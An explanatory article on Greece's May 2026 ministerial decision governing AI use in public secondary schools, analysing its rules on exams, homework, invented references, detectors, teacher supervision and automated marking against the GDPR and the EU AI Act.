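# Greece's 2026 rules on the use of AI in schools

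## What Greece issued in May 2026 and which schools it covers

In May 2026 Greece issued its first rules on the use of artificial intelligence in secondary schools. The rules are a ministerial decision, a regulation that ministers can make under powers an existing law gives them. Sofia Zacharaki, the minister of education, religious affairs and sports, and Dimitris Papastergiou, the minister of digital governance and AI, signed it. Teachers and pupils may use AI tools if they wish, with a teacher supervising. Pupils may not use them in written tests unless the teacher expressly allows it, and may not hand in homework that is largely the work of an AI tool. Schools may not leave the assessment of a pupil or a teacher entirely to software. Nobody may enter names, marks or other identifying details into an AI system. One teacher in each school becomes its AI-use coordinator.

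The ministries wrote about AI tools in general, but much of what concerned them comes from generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. ChatGPT is the example most pupils will know. Such software can write a passable history essay in a few seconds, but it can also cite books that do not exist.

Zacharaki has described the decision as fully in line with the two EU laws behind it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, governs what organisations, including schools, may do with information about identifiable people. The EU AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, dates from June 2024 and sets duties for AI systems according to the risk they carry. Greece also needs its own arrangements for supervising AI systems under the Act, and Papastergiou's ministry has drafted a bill to create them. The state General Accounting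 Office's *Έκθεση Γενικού Λογιστηρίου του Κράτους* (2026) reports on the bill.

### From Brussels to the Gazette

Zacharaki told her European colleagues about the decision at a meeting of EU education ministers in Brussels on 11 May, a day before it was published. The ministers also approved a text on teachers and AI, Συμβούλιο της Ευρωπαϊκής Ένωσης's *Συμπεράσματα του Συμβουλίου σχετικά με τους εκπαιδευτικούς στην εποχή της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026). Its message, as summarised in To Manifesto's *Greece is getting rules for the safe and pedagogical use*, was that AI helps learning only with human supervision, protection of personal data and respect for the teacher's role. The Greek rules have much the same themes.

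Council conclusions of this sort are political commitments and are not usually legally binding. The Institute of Educational Policy (IEP), the public body that advises the Greek education ministry, made this point about an earlier set in Υπουργείο Παιδείας's *Απάντηση στην Ερώτηση με αριθμ. πρωτ. 3900/16-3-2026* (2026), a ministry reply to members of parliament. Zacharaki, by contrast, presented the Greek decision as a binding framework.

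In her statement from Brussels, Zacharaki spoke of a decision "we are issuing jointly" with the digital governance ministry. The Government Gazette, the official journal for Greek laws and regulations, published the decision the next day, 12 May, in issue 2639 of series B. The ministries then announced it publicly, and Protothema's *Greece introduces, for the first time, a comprehensive framework* (2026), an English version of the announcement, went online at 07:51 on 13 May. Zacharaki had also reminded the Brussels meeting of a separate measure, a ban on social media for children under 15 from 1 January 2027. Carassava reported both the ban and the school rules in *Greece First in EU to Bind AI in Classrooms by Law*.

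### What a ministerial decision is

Parliament often passes a law that settles a principle and leaves the details to a minister, who sets them in a decision published in series B of the Gazette. An ordinary example from February 2026 is Εφημερίδα της Κυβερνήσεως's *Καθορισμός θεμάτων σχετικά με τη διαχείριση των πληροφοριών* (2026), a decision on how myschool, the education ministry's information system, operates. It opens by citing an article of a 2019 law and then the GDPR.

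Ministerial decisions like this one set the rules for Greek secondary schools. A joint ministerial decision of September 2024 covers the dates of the school year, enrolment, absences and discipline. Another, from 2020, gives every secondary school a "school life counsellor", or two if it has more than 150 pupils, according to the ministry's June reply to parliament (Υπουργείο Παιδείας, *Απάντηση στην Ερώτηση με αριθμ. πρωτ. 4969/04-05-2026*, 2026). The AI decision gives each school a coordinator through the same kind of act, which head teachers already know.

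### Which schools

Greek children enter secondary education at about 12, after six years of primary school. They spend three years in a gymnasio and then, usually, three in a lykeio, which may be general or vocational. The vocational type, known as EPAL, includes day and evening schools.

The decision applies to all public secondary schools, including the gymnasio, the general lykeio and the EPAL, and covers both in-person lessons and distance learning. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, published the clearest account of this scope in June with ReferNet Greece. Covering distance learning matters in practice because Greece has so many small islands. The Panhellenic School Network, the state network that gives schools internet access, accounts and online services, also carries live online lessons and video conferences. The IEP has singled out pupils on islands and in remote villages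 as the ones who gain most from them.

The rules do not cover primary schools or kindergartens. This was easy for parents to miss in May because the ministries' announcement refers throughout to "schools" and "every school unit" and never uses the word "secondary". Someone who read only the Greek text, reprinted on 14 May in Orthodoxia News Agency's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη στα σχολεία* (2026), would assume that the rules covered a class of eight-year-olds. Headlines were no clearer. In July, the newspaper Efimerida ton Syntakton published *Πώς η Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη μπήκε στα σχολεία* ("How artificial intelligence entered the schools") by Μαντενιώτης (2026) with a headline about children who learn AI even before the alphabet, although children that young are well below the age at which the decision starts to apply.

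Rules for one school level also don't automatically apply to the other. When members of parliament asked in March about pupils and screens, the education ministry cited a yearly circular for primary schools, which bans mobile phones on school premises, and the 2024 joint decision for secondary schools. To extend the AI rules to primary schools, the government will presumably have to issue a separate act.

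It is unclear whether the decision covers private schools. Cedefop says it applies to "all public secondary schools", which on a plain reading leaves them out. But Cedefop is the only source for the word "public", and neither it nor the ministries mention private schools, so these sources don't show that the decision expressly excludes them. A private lykeio is still subject to the GDPR and the AI Act, which apply to both public and private bodies.

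### The problem the ministers described

The ministers wanted AI to support pupils without replacing personal effort, critical thinking or the teacher. They also wanted protection against misinformation, algorithmic bias (systematic skew in what a system produces), harmful content and abuse of the technology, and they particularly stressed the personal data of minors. According to Cedefop, the decision is also meant to support teaching and build digital skills. *Digital Guardrails*, by Carassava, quotes Zacharaki as saying in Brussels, "We want AI in education, but with rules, responsibility, and always under teacher supervision." She was still making the case in July, when Πούλος (2026), in *Η υπουργός Παιδείας Σοφία Ζαχαράκη στο iefimerida*, published an interview with her under the headline that AI is in the schools but does not replace the teacher.

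The announcement gives no figures for these problems, such as how many pupils hand in essays written by a chatbot or how many schools have had to deal with a faked video of a pupil. The concerns are common, though. The Council of Europe, the human-rights organisation in Strasbourg, has warned that AI in education carries risks for children's rights, privacy and equal treatment, and that most of the systems in use are "untested at scale". The lack of testing is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show how large the problem is in Greek schools.

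In July 2026 Tom Duff Gordon, OpenAI's head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, told a conference that 84% of young people in Greece use AI tools, the highest share in Europe. This is the best recent figure on use, but OpenAI makes ChatGPT and has a stake in the number. The Cypriot newspaper Politis reported it in *Πρωτιά της Ελλάδας στην Ευρώπη για τη χρήση AI από νέους* (2026) without giving an age range, survey name or method.

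The figure covers "young people", which could well include university students and people in their first jobs, and the share among 13-year-olds in a gymnasio might be quite different. It also doesn't show how often anyone uses the tools, or whether they use them for schoolwork. The only pupil number Duff Gordon gave was for a ChatGPT pilot that OpenAI runs with the government, with somewhat more than 2,000 pupils in 20 gymnasia, and that number doesn't show how pupils use AI nationally.

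Still, even if the true figure were well below 84%, a large share of older pupils would have encountered these tools before their schools had any rules about them. The standfirst of Μαντενιώτης's article describes AI as optional for teachers and unavoidable for pupils. A school can decide not to use AI in lessons, but it will still receive homework from pupils who have AI on their phones.

### The main rules

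The list below is based on the ministries' Greek summary of the decision, not the gazetted text. Press reports are convenient but don't always match the ministries' wording. For instance, Carassava wrote that AI systems are "barred from grading students", but the ministries ban only fully automated assessment. In To Manifesto's *A comprehensive framework for the safe use of AI in schools*, the English translation says the ministries stressed the privacy of "adults", but the Greek word means minors.

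- **Purpose:** AI tools may support learning but may not replace a pupil's own effort.
- **Choice:** use is voluntary for pupils and teachers, and has no effect on their assessment or their standing at school or at work.
- **Supervision:** a teacher supervises all use.
- **Exams:** pupils may not use AI in written exams or tests, unless the teacher has expressly provided for controlled use.
- **Homework:** AI may not produce a pupil's assignment entirely or to a significant extent.
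- **Assessment:** no fully automated assessment of pupils or teachers.
- **Personal data:** nobody may enter names, photographs, voice samples, marks, health data or anything else that could identify a pupil or teacher.
- **Profiling:** nobody may create profiles of pupils or teachers, or process data about their personality or behaviour.
- **Fakes:** no deepfakes (realistic fake images, sound or video of a person) without consent, and no invented references or sources.
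- **Unapproved software:** no unauthorised development or use of AI applications.
- **Coordinator:** one teacher in each school follows how people there use AI and is the contact for safety and data protection.
- **Access:** users log in securely through the Panhellenic School Network, where the tool supports it.
- **Prior check:** a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written study of the risks to people, must come before any AI system goes into use.
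- **Security:** anonymous data, or data with codes in place of identifying details; records of all processing; human oversight; regular risk assessments; compliance with international security standards.
- **Information and training:** each school holds at least one event a year for pupils and parents, and teachers receive training that the IEP has approved.

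## Exams and homework: when a pupil may use AI

Under the May decision, pupils may not use AI in written exams and tests unless the teacher has expressly provided for controlled use. They also may not use AI tools to produce an assignment "entirely or to a significant extent", in Protothema's translation.

The Greek announcement, which Orthodoxia News Agency reprinted, bans AI by default in exams, tests and *diagonismata*. In a Greek school, a "test" is usually a short quiz and a *diagonisma* is a longer paper that fills a lesson, so the ban covers everything from a ten-minute vocabulary check to the end-of-year exams. A pupil who uses ChatGPT during a test can't excuse it by saying that nobody had forbidden it.

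The ministries don't define "controlled". Presumably the teacher decides which tool pupils may use, for which question and for how long. An informatics teacher might let the class use one chatbot on the school's computers for the last of four questions, and collect the chats along with the answers. But AI use is voluntary and must not affect a pupil's assessment, so pupils who decline to use the chatbot need a way to earn the same marks.

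The homework rule covers more than homework, because the Greek phrase means "student assignments" and would include a term project or a piece written in class. The rule is also stricter than some press coverage suggests. Carassava wrote that assignments "cannot be produced entirely by AI", but the ministries also rule out assignments produced by AI "to a significant extent". Carassava's wording would allow a pupil to write the opening paragraph and have ChatGPT write the other four, which the ministries' rule forbids.

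Oddly, the ministries allow no exception to this rule. A teacher can allow AI in a test but apparently can't approve an essay that ChatGPT mostly wrote. A teacher who wants to work with such essays in class can easily get round this by having pupils generate a page on, for example, the Peloponnesian War and hand in their own list of its mistakes.

### Invented references

The decision also bans false bibliographic references and non-existent sources. Chatbots produce these because they generate text by predicting likely words, which can result in a plausible author, title and year that don't belong to any real book. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, found that 55% of the citations from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were invented. Both models are now old, and chatbots that search the web rely less on prediction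 for their references, but they can still give pupils references to books that don't exist.

This ban applies regardless of how much of the assignment AI produced. Suppose a pupil writes every word of an essay on the Asia Minor Catastrophe of 1922 herself, but asks a chatbot for three sources to put at the end, and one of them doesn't exist. She has kept the homework rule but, on a literal reading, broken this one, even if she believed the source was real, because the ministries' wording has no test of intent. A sensible teacher would treat her differently from a pupil who made up a source on purpose.

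The rule against non-existent sources is by far the easiest of these to enforce, because a teacher can look up a title in a library catalogue in a minute or two. A real book that does not support the essay's claim is a harder case, because citing it is bad scholarship but the book is not a "non-existent source".

### The Panhellenic exams

The Panhellenic exams are the national written exams that decide university places. Pupils sit them at the end of the lykeio, in late May and June, so the 2026 round came within weeks of the decision. The ministries don't mention them in the announcement. Because they are written, the ban covers them on a plain reading, but it changes very little because the education ministry's instructions to candidates have for years barred mobile phones, calculators and other electronic devices from the exam room.

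Controlled use seems unworkable in the national exams. A central committee sets the same paper for candidates across the country, and the invigilators cannot change it to provide for AI. The exception makes sense for papers that a teacher sets for her own class. End-of-year exams in the lykeio fall in between, since in many subjects half the questions come from a national question bank.

The Panhellenic exams matter more for the homework rule, because a pupil who has had a chatbot do the exercises for two years will sit them without it. In informatics, candidates even write their programs on paper, in a Greek teaching language called ΓΛΩΣΣΑ ("language").

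### What counts as "a significant extent"

The ministries give no percentage or examples, and the phrase has at least two readings. A teacher could consider how much of the finished text came from AI, or how much of the work the pupil was meant to practise was done by AI. The two readings often lead to the same judgement, but not always.

Guidance for a different setting gives some support to the reading based on the purpose of the task. In June, eTwinning (2026), an EU scheme in which schools from different countries run joint projects, put a Greek guide to AI out for consultation. The guide advises against using AI where it would defeat the aim of an activity, such as building an argument or learning to write. It accepts the use of AI to help generate and organise ideas and to overcome language barriers. The guide covers eTwinning projects and is not an official interpretation of the decision,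 but it may be useful to a teacher looking for a worked-out position in Greek.

The wording allows a pupil to ask a chatbot to explain a theorem and then write the proof himself, because AI has produced none of what he hands in. This reason no longer holds if the explanation contained the whole proof and he copied it out, changing the letters.

If an informatics assignment is to write code, a pupil breaks the rule by having AI write all of it, but not by writing the program and asking AI why line 12 fails. Only the cases in between are unclear, such as when AI writes one function out of six, but that function is the difficult one. It is a small share of the lines but may be most of what the teacher wanted to see.

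Outlines are harder to judge. If AI proposes five headings for an essay on social media and the pupil writes all 600 words, AI's share of the text is tiny. But when the class has spent a month learning to structure an argument, AI has done the part that mattered. The wording leaves this to the teacher, and the answer could reasonably differ between a Greek lesson and a biology lesson.

The rule clearly forbids a pupil from writing her English homework in Greek and having AI translate it, because the English she hands in was produced by AI. If she has AI translate a French article so that she can read it for a history project, the assignment is still her own work. Under the eTwinning draft, pupils could also use AI translation to talk to a partner school abroad.

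The hardest of the five cases is the pupil with weak Greek. A boy who arrived in Athens two years ago might understand photosynthesis but write a page about it full of grammatical mistakes, then ask AI to rewrite it. The AI changes almost every sentence, but all the ideas are his. The ministries' wording does not settle whether this breaks the rule in biology, where it does on the first reading but not on the second. In a Greek lesson, it would break the rule on both readings. A strict biology teacher would in effect mark him down for his Greek, while a lenient one might never find out how much help he needs with the language.

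Some institutions ask students to disclose their use of AI instead of trying to measure its share of the work. The University of Geneva's *General principles for using GAI* require students to declare a tool whenever it writes, rewrites, translates or summarises content. Under that rule, the boy would add a line at the bottom of the page and the teacher would decide how to take it into account. Even with disclosure, the Geneva rules forbid generating content with no personal contribution. The Greek ministries mention no duty to declare, though the eTwinning drafters call it misleading to present AI content as purely a pupil's own. The announcement doesn't stop Greek teachers from asking for a declaration, and it would help if they said which kinds of help are allowed when they set the task.

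### The argument for the rules

The case for the two rules is that pupils learn through effort, that AI can replace that effort, and that a test without AI shows what they have learned. If these claims are right, schools should keep AI out of most tests and stop pupils from using it to do most of their homework.

There is good evidence that effort helps. In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), students read a passage and then either reread it or tried to recall it. A week later, those who had practised recall remembered 56% of the ideas, against 42% for those who had reread the passage. But plenty of effort teaches nothing useful. A pupil who spends an hour hunting for a missing bracket learns little about programming. *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (Sweller and Cooper, 1985) found that beginners who studied worked solutions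 then solved similar problems faster, and with fewer errors, than beginners who had practised by solving problems themselves. The premise should therefore cover only effort on what the pupil is supposed to be learning. This also favours the reading of "significant extent" that considers the purpose of the task.

AI can replace a pupil's effort, but it can also ask questions, give hints and refuse to hand over the answer. Pupils can also avoid the effort without AI. Greek pupils have long had printed solution books, and many families pay for private cram schools called *frontistiria*. A rule aimed at AI doesn't cover the parent who rewrites an essay or the private tutor who more or less dictates it. This is unfair, because those kinds of help take time or money that some families lack, but it doesn't show that copying from a chatbot is harmless.

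Someone who can't write a proof will struggle to tell whether a chatbot's proof is any good, which is a reason to test pupils without AI. Critics object that adults work with AI, so a test without it measures performance in a situation pupils will rarely meet again. They have a point, and the exception for controlled use lets teachers also test how well pupils work with AI. Timed tests also have the older fault of rewarding speed and calm nerves along with knowledge, which banning AI neither fixes nor worsens.

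### What happens when pupils practise with AI

In the autumn of 2023, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani, Alp Sungu and colleagues tested whether AI help leaves pupils with less knowledge in a Turkish high school. They published the results in PNAS as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025). Nearly a thousand pupils took part in four 90-minute maths sessions. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised on a set of problems, and then they sat an exam on the same material without any help.

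The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three conditions, which differed only in what pupils could use during practice. Some pupils had just their books and notes. Others had "GPT Base", a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4, much like ordinary ChatGPT. The rest had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but was given the correct solutions, teachers' notes on common mistakes, and instructions to give hints rather than answers.

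During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those with no AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while pupils who had practised with GPT Tutor did about as well as the no-AI group. These are relative differences, so if the no-AI group had averaged 50 out of 100 in the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged between 41 and 42.

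The pupils who had used GPT Base didn't think they had learned any less, so it is doubtful that pupils will correct the habit by themselves.

This is strong evidence for the second premise, from a setting very similar to a Greek lykeio. But it covers only one school and one subject, and pupils took each exam straight after practising. GPT Base also got the problems right only about half the time, so some pupils were copying mistakes. Today's models make far fewer errors in school maths. That might reduce the harm, because pupils would be reading correct solutions, but it might also increase it, because pupils have even less reason to think when they can rely on the answers.

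Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among adults in a trial for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), they asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete tasks with a Python library they had never used, half of them with an AI assistant. The AI group then averaged 50% on a quiz, and the others 67%. How people used the assistant also seemed to matter. Those who had it write the code tended to score below 40%, while those who asked it to explain concepts scored 65% or more. But these subgroups were tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so better programmers may have asked better questions. Still, the pattern fits the distinction between having AI write the informatics homework and having it explain an error.

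The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that runs the PISA school tests, came to much the same view in its *Digital Education Outlook 2026*. It warned that general-purpose chatbots can improve the work pupils hand in without improving what they learn, and it saw more promise in tools designed for teaching. The OECD relies partly on the Turkish trial, so its view adds less support than it seems to.

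Other trials favour AI, sometimes clearly. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial that Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, a British maths platform, ran with 165 pupils in five UK secondary schools. Pupils who got stuck chatted either with a human tutor or with LearnLM, Google's teaching model, whose messages a human tutor checked before they were sent. The tutors approved about 76% of these messages with little or no change. Pupils who had worked with LearnLM then solved 66.2% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 60.7% for those who had a human tutor alone. The trial was small and Google had an interest in the result, but it compared AI with human tutors, which is a much harder test than comparing it with no help.

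*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) tested a six-week after-school programme in Nigeria in which secondary pupils used a chatbot with guidance from teachers. Pupils with a place in the programme scored about 0.3 of a standard deviation higher on a final test than pupils without one. That is a large effect for so short a programme, but the comparison group got no extra lessons, so some of the gain may come from the extra teaching time.

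*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung et al., 2026) reports a trial in Taiwan in which nearly 800 high-school pupils used the same AI tutor for a Python course. Half worked through the problems in a fixed order. For the other half, software chose each next problem according to how the pupil was doing. The second group scored about 0.15 of a standard deviation higher in the final exam. Since every pupil had the tutor, the result doesn't show that learning with AI is better than learning without it, but it does suggest that a tool's design can matter, as well as whether pupils have one.

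The trials support the homework rule where pupils use AI to get answers. They don't support a general ban on AI help, which Greece hasn't imposed. They also point to a gap in the rule, which depends on how much of the assignment AI produced, whereas the harm in Turkey came from how pupils practised. A pupil can read a chatbot's full solution to every exercise, write out her own version from memory and perhaps stay within the rule, though she may well learn less than a classmate who struggled through the exercises.

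### Can a teacher tell?

A homework rule has little effect if nobody can tell who has broken it. Many schools abroad use detectors, which are programs trained on large numbers of human and AI texts to estimate how likely it is that AI wrote a given text. Part of the problem with these detectors is mathematical.

Suppose pupils hand in 1,000 essays, 50 of them written by AI, and a detector flags 80% of the AI essays and 2% of the rest. These figures are assumed but plausible. The detector would flag 40 AI essays and miss 10. It would also flag 19 of the 950 essays that pupils wrote themselves. So 19 of the 59 flagged pupils, about a third, would have done nothing wrong.

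The share of accused pupils who are innocent depends heavily on how common cheating is, which a teacher rarely knows. If AI had written 300 of the 1,000 essays, the same detector would flag 240 guilty pupils and 14 innocent ones, so only about 6% of the accused would be innocent. The risk to each pupil also grows with every essay. A pupil who honestly writes 20 essays in a year, each with a 2% chance of being wrongly flagged, has about a one in three chance of being accused at least once, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, which is worse for some pupils, because a detector that mistakes a pupil's style for AI writing will flag her repeatedly.

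The best detectors are now much better than that. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested several on 1,992 human passages and on AI versions of them. The best commercial detector, Pangram, made almost no mistakes on longer passages. A free open-source detector wrongly flagged around a third or more of the human passages, depending on the type of text. GPTZero, another popular detector, missed about half or more of the AI passages after they were run through a tool that disguises machine writing. So how well detection works depends a lot on which detector a school uses.

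A Greek teacher would still be rash to rely on these numbers. The passages were in English and included news articles, reviews and CVs, not the homework of 14-year-olds. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul, Mao and colleagues, 2023) found that seven detectors of the time wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers as AI-written, but made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. Detectors have improved since, but the finding is a reason to test them on Greek essays by pupils with another first language before trusting them.

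Detectors also raise two problems specific to Greece. First, a detector is itself an AI system, so the decision's other rules apply to it: no unauthorised applications, no identifying details, and a DPIA before anyone uses it. A teacher who pastes a named pupil's essay into a free website to check for AI may break these rules. Second, a detector estimates whether AI wrote the words, not whether AI produced the assignment "to a significant extent". It might well flag the boy's photosynthesis essay, even though the ideas were all his own.

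### Talking to the pupil

A teacher who doubts an essay can use an older method and question the pupil about it for five minutes, asking why she put the second argument before the third or what she meant by a particular word. She can usually answer if she wrote the essay. She may also be able to answer if she only studied it the night before, but then she has at least learned something. Greek teachers already question pupils aloud in ordinary lessons, so this needs no new procedure.

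At five minutes per pupil, a class of 25 takes 125 minutes, or nearly three 45-minute lessons. Checking five randomly chosen pupils per assignment takes 25 minutes and still gives everyone a reason to prepare. The method is also hard on pupils who are shy, stammer or have weak Greek, so a poor answer should lead to another conversation or a short piece of written work before any penalty. The ministries' announcement specifies no penalty for breaking the homework rule.

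Supervised writing avoids the accusation that AI wrote a pupil's essay. Pupils can research a topic at home, with AI if they like, and then write the essay by hand in class. This takes up a lesson, but it gives the teacher a text she knows is theirs and can compare with later homework. It suits a 400-word essay better than a six-week project.

For long projects, the eTwinning text suggests that pupils show the stages of their work, record how they used AI, and explain which of its suggestions they accepted or rejected. A determined pupil can fake such a record, and can use AI to do it. But for many pupils, doing the project would be quicker than faking three drafts and a page of reasons and then answering questions about them in front of the class.

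## Human oversight: supervision in class and limits on automated marking

The supervision rule applies while pupils are working, whereas questioning a pupil about an essay happens afterwards. The ban on fully automated assessment is separate from the supervision rule, so a school could follow one and break the other. For example, a teacher might supervise a class using a chatbot, then give the pupils marks that a program produced and nobody checked.

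Human oversight, one of the decision's security safeguards, means that a person can monitor, correct and overrule an AI system. A teacher in the classroom can still have none of these powers, for instance if the software doesn't let her see or stop a pupil's chat.

### 25 pupils at 25 screens

The ministries say that a teacher "always" supervises the use of AI, but they don't explain how closely. This can't require constant watching, because the homework rule leaves room for some help from AI and teachers aren't present when pupils do their homework. Either the supervision rule covers only lessons, or a teacher can supervise homework by deciding beforehand what help pupils may use and looking at the results afterwards. The second reading fits the word "always" better.

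Even during a lesson, a teacher has little time to supervise each pupil. If she spends 10 minutes of a 45-minute lesson explaining the task, she has 35 minutes left for 25 pupils, or 84 seconds each. While she helps one, she can't closely watch the other 24. She will probably notice if a pupil is playing a game or close to tears, but probably not if the chatbot gets a date wrong in its ninth answer to a quiet pupil.

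In 2024 Greece introduced two AI assistants for schools under AI4edu, an EU-funded project. One of them, Teacher Mate, has a dashboard for monitoring pupils, according to Greek Reporter's *Greece Launches Artificial Intelligence in Public Schools* (2024). Such software can help a little with supervision, but it doesn't give the teacher more time to read the AI's answers. If each of 25 pupils gets ten 100-word answers in a lesson, the class receives 25,000 words, which would take one person about an hour and three quarters to read.

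In the Turkish maths trial, the pupils who learned less with the ordinary chat window had practised in class with teachers present. The trial didn't compare supervised pupils with unsupervised ones, so teachers may well have prevented a worse result. But their presence evidently wasn't enough to protect learning without a tool built for tutoring.

The European Commission also makes this distinction in its *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data* (2026), a non-binding text for teachers that revises a 2022 edition. The guidelines separate AI made for education from general-purpose models, which "may lack the appropriate safeguards" for a classroom. Choosing a suitable tool before the lesson is a good part of a teacher's supervision.

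A teacher can also reduce the number of screens. If a class of 25 works in pairs, she has 13 screens to watch instead of 25, and the pupils have to discuss what to ask. If the class shares one chatbot on the projector, she can read every answer and stop to ask the class whether it is true. This is the only arrangement in which she supervises everything, but each pupil gets less practice.

### Whether AI may mark at all

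The rules ban fully automated marking. The word "fully" appears in the Greek text that Orthodoxia News Agency reprinted and in Protothema's English version. Cedefop, which lists the gazetted decision among its references, also includes it. Carassava writes more broadly that AI may not grade pupils, which would stop a teacher from even asking an AI tool to suggest a mark.

England's education department tells teachers they can use AI to help with marking, in Education Hub's *AI in schools and colleges* (2025). New York City's public schools prohibit AI in grading altogether, according to GovTech's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*. The Greek ministers included the word "fully" in their rule, so they probably did not want a ban as broad as New York's.

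Two other lines in the announcement give Carassava's version some support. One is that AI use "does not affect evaluation". This most naturally means that pupils and teachers gain or lose nothing by choosing to use AI, but it could also mean that AI must not influence marks at all. The other is that AI is "exclusively to support learning", and an end-of-term mark arguably doesn't support learning. But if these lines already kept AI out of all marking, the ministers would have had no reason to ban fully automated marking separately. It is therefore more likely that the announcement allows AI to help with marking, within the data rules, but requires a teacher to decide.

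### What "fully" means

The ministries don't define "fully automated". The closest legal guide is Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Such decisions are allowed if a law authorises them, a contract requires them or the person explicitly consents, but the person must have safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, these include the right to have a human review the case.

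Europe's data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that a decision is "solely" automated under Article 22 unless a person with the authority and competence to change the outcome is meaningfully involved. A clerk who routinely applies what the computer produces doesn't count, because an organisation could then escape Article 22 by paying someone to click "approve".

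The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to repay loans and passes the scores to banks. After a bank refused a loan to a person known in the case as OQ, OQ asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise people would be left without an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA, which could, would have no duty to do so.

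An AI tool that proposes marks resembles SCHUFA, and the teacher resembles the bank. If she draws strongly on the proposal, it may count as the decision, even though her name is on the report card. The comparison is imperfect because a school that runs its own marking tool is responsible for both the proposal and the mark, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. Article 22 also applies only to decisions with serious effects, which probably include a mark that determines whether a pupil moves up a year but not one for a ten-minute vocabulary quiz. The ministries' summary of the Greek ban includes no such threshold, so the ban seems to cover the quiz too.

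England argued over what counts as an automated decision in 2020, when the pandemic forced it to cancel exams. Ofqual, the exam regulator, used a statistical model to adjust the grades that teachers had proposed, and the model lowered about 39% of A-level grades, which decide university places. Ofqual maintained that this was not automated decision-making, because teachers and exam-board staff took part in the process. Teachers had supplied grades and rankings, but a pupil whose B had become a D could reasonably reply that no teacher had decided on the D. Human input at the start of a process is a poor substitute for a person who can change the result at the end. The government dropped the model's grades within days.

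### Some hard cases

If AI proposes marks for 100 history essays and the teacher changes none of them, this alone doesn't prove that she broke the rule, because she may have read every essay and agreed with every mark. If a careful teacher would want to change 1% of the tool's marks, the chance of no changes in 100 essays is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If she would want to change 10%, the chance is about 1 in 38,000. These figures assume that each essay is independent of the others, which is only roughly true. Two good teachers often disagree about history essays, so 100 unchanged marks out of 100 is a strong sign that nobody was really marking.

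A simpler test is how long the teacher spent on each essay. A teacher who approved the tool's marks for 100 essays in half an hour spent 18 seconds on each, too little to read it. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, those marks count as the tool's decisions.

Multiple-choice answers are an easier case, because software that compares them with a key applies a judgement the teacher made when she wrote the key. Such a program arguably isn't AI at all under the EU AI Act, which defines an AI system as one that "infers" how to produce its output. Online quizzes that mark themselves are much older than ChatGPT, and the ministers are unlikely to have meant to abolish them. The case would be different if AI wrote the questions, chose the correct answers and recorded the marks without a teacher reading any of it. A teacher should in any case check a question that nearly everyone got wrong, since the mistake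 may be in the key.

AI4edu's other assistant, Study Buddy, grades pupils' answers. If a pupil uses it to test herself before a written test (*diagonisma*) and the grade isn't used for anything else, it hardly seems to be an "assessment" in the school's sense. If the teacher copies that grade into her register, the ban may apply.

Having AI draft the comments seems acceptable if the teacher sets the mark herself, but much depends on which comes first. If she reads the essay, decides on 14 out of 20 and then asks for a draft comment explaining her reasons, the judgement is hers. If she first reads three AI paragraphs about a "weak and disorganised argument", her 14 might become a 12 without her knowing why. She also has to read the comment before the pupil does, because a false remark about his work is bad assessment even when the mark is right.

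If software flags a pupil as at risk of failing and the flag automatically moves the pupil to a lower group, that is a decision about the pupil, even though no mark is given. A flag that only leads a teacher to talk to the pupil seems harmless. However the flag is used, the software may also amount to profiling, which the rules ban separately, so a Greek school probably can't use it on identifiable pupils even with a teacher in charge.

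The US state of Wisconsin has used an early-warning system of this kind for about a decade. The news organisation The Markup reported in 2023 that the system's false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black pupils than for white pupils. In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo and colleagues found that the system ranked pupils by risk fairly well, but they couldn't rule out that it had no effect on graduation rates. Schools seem to have found it easier to identify the pupils who needed help than to help them.

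The ban also protects teachers. Houston's school district used to rate teachers partly by a secret formula based on their pupils' test scores. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' lawsuit to go ahead because they had no way to check whether their own scores were correct, and the district later settled. A Greek head teacher who approved a software ranking without being able to explain it would have a similar problem.

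### The EU AI Act in schools

The AI Act treats four uses in education as high-risk, which means that the systems are legal but come with heavy duties:

- deciding who gets into a school or course, or assigning people to one
- evaluating what people have learned, including when the result steers their further learning
- assessing what level of education someone should receive
- monitoring pupils for forbidden behaviour during tests

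Marking tools fall under the evaluation of learning, and exam-monitoring software falls under the last item. The Act's employment rules also classify systems that evaluate teachers' performance as high-risk.

Systems are exempt if they don't materially influence a decision, for example because they do a narrow preparatory job or improve work that a person has already finished. A tool that corrects the spelling in a teacher's own comments would presumably qualify, but one that proposes the mark would be unlikely to. Systems that profile people are never exempt.

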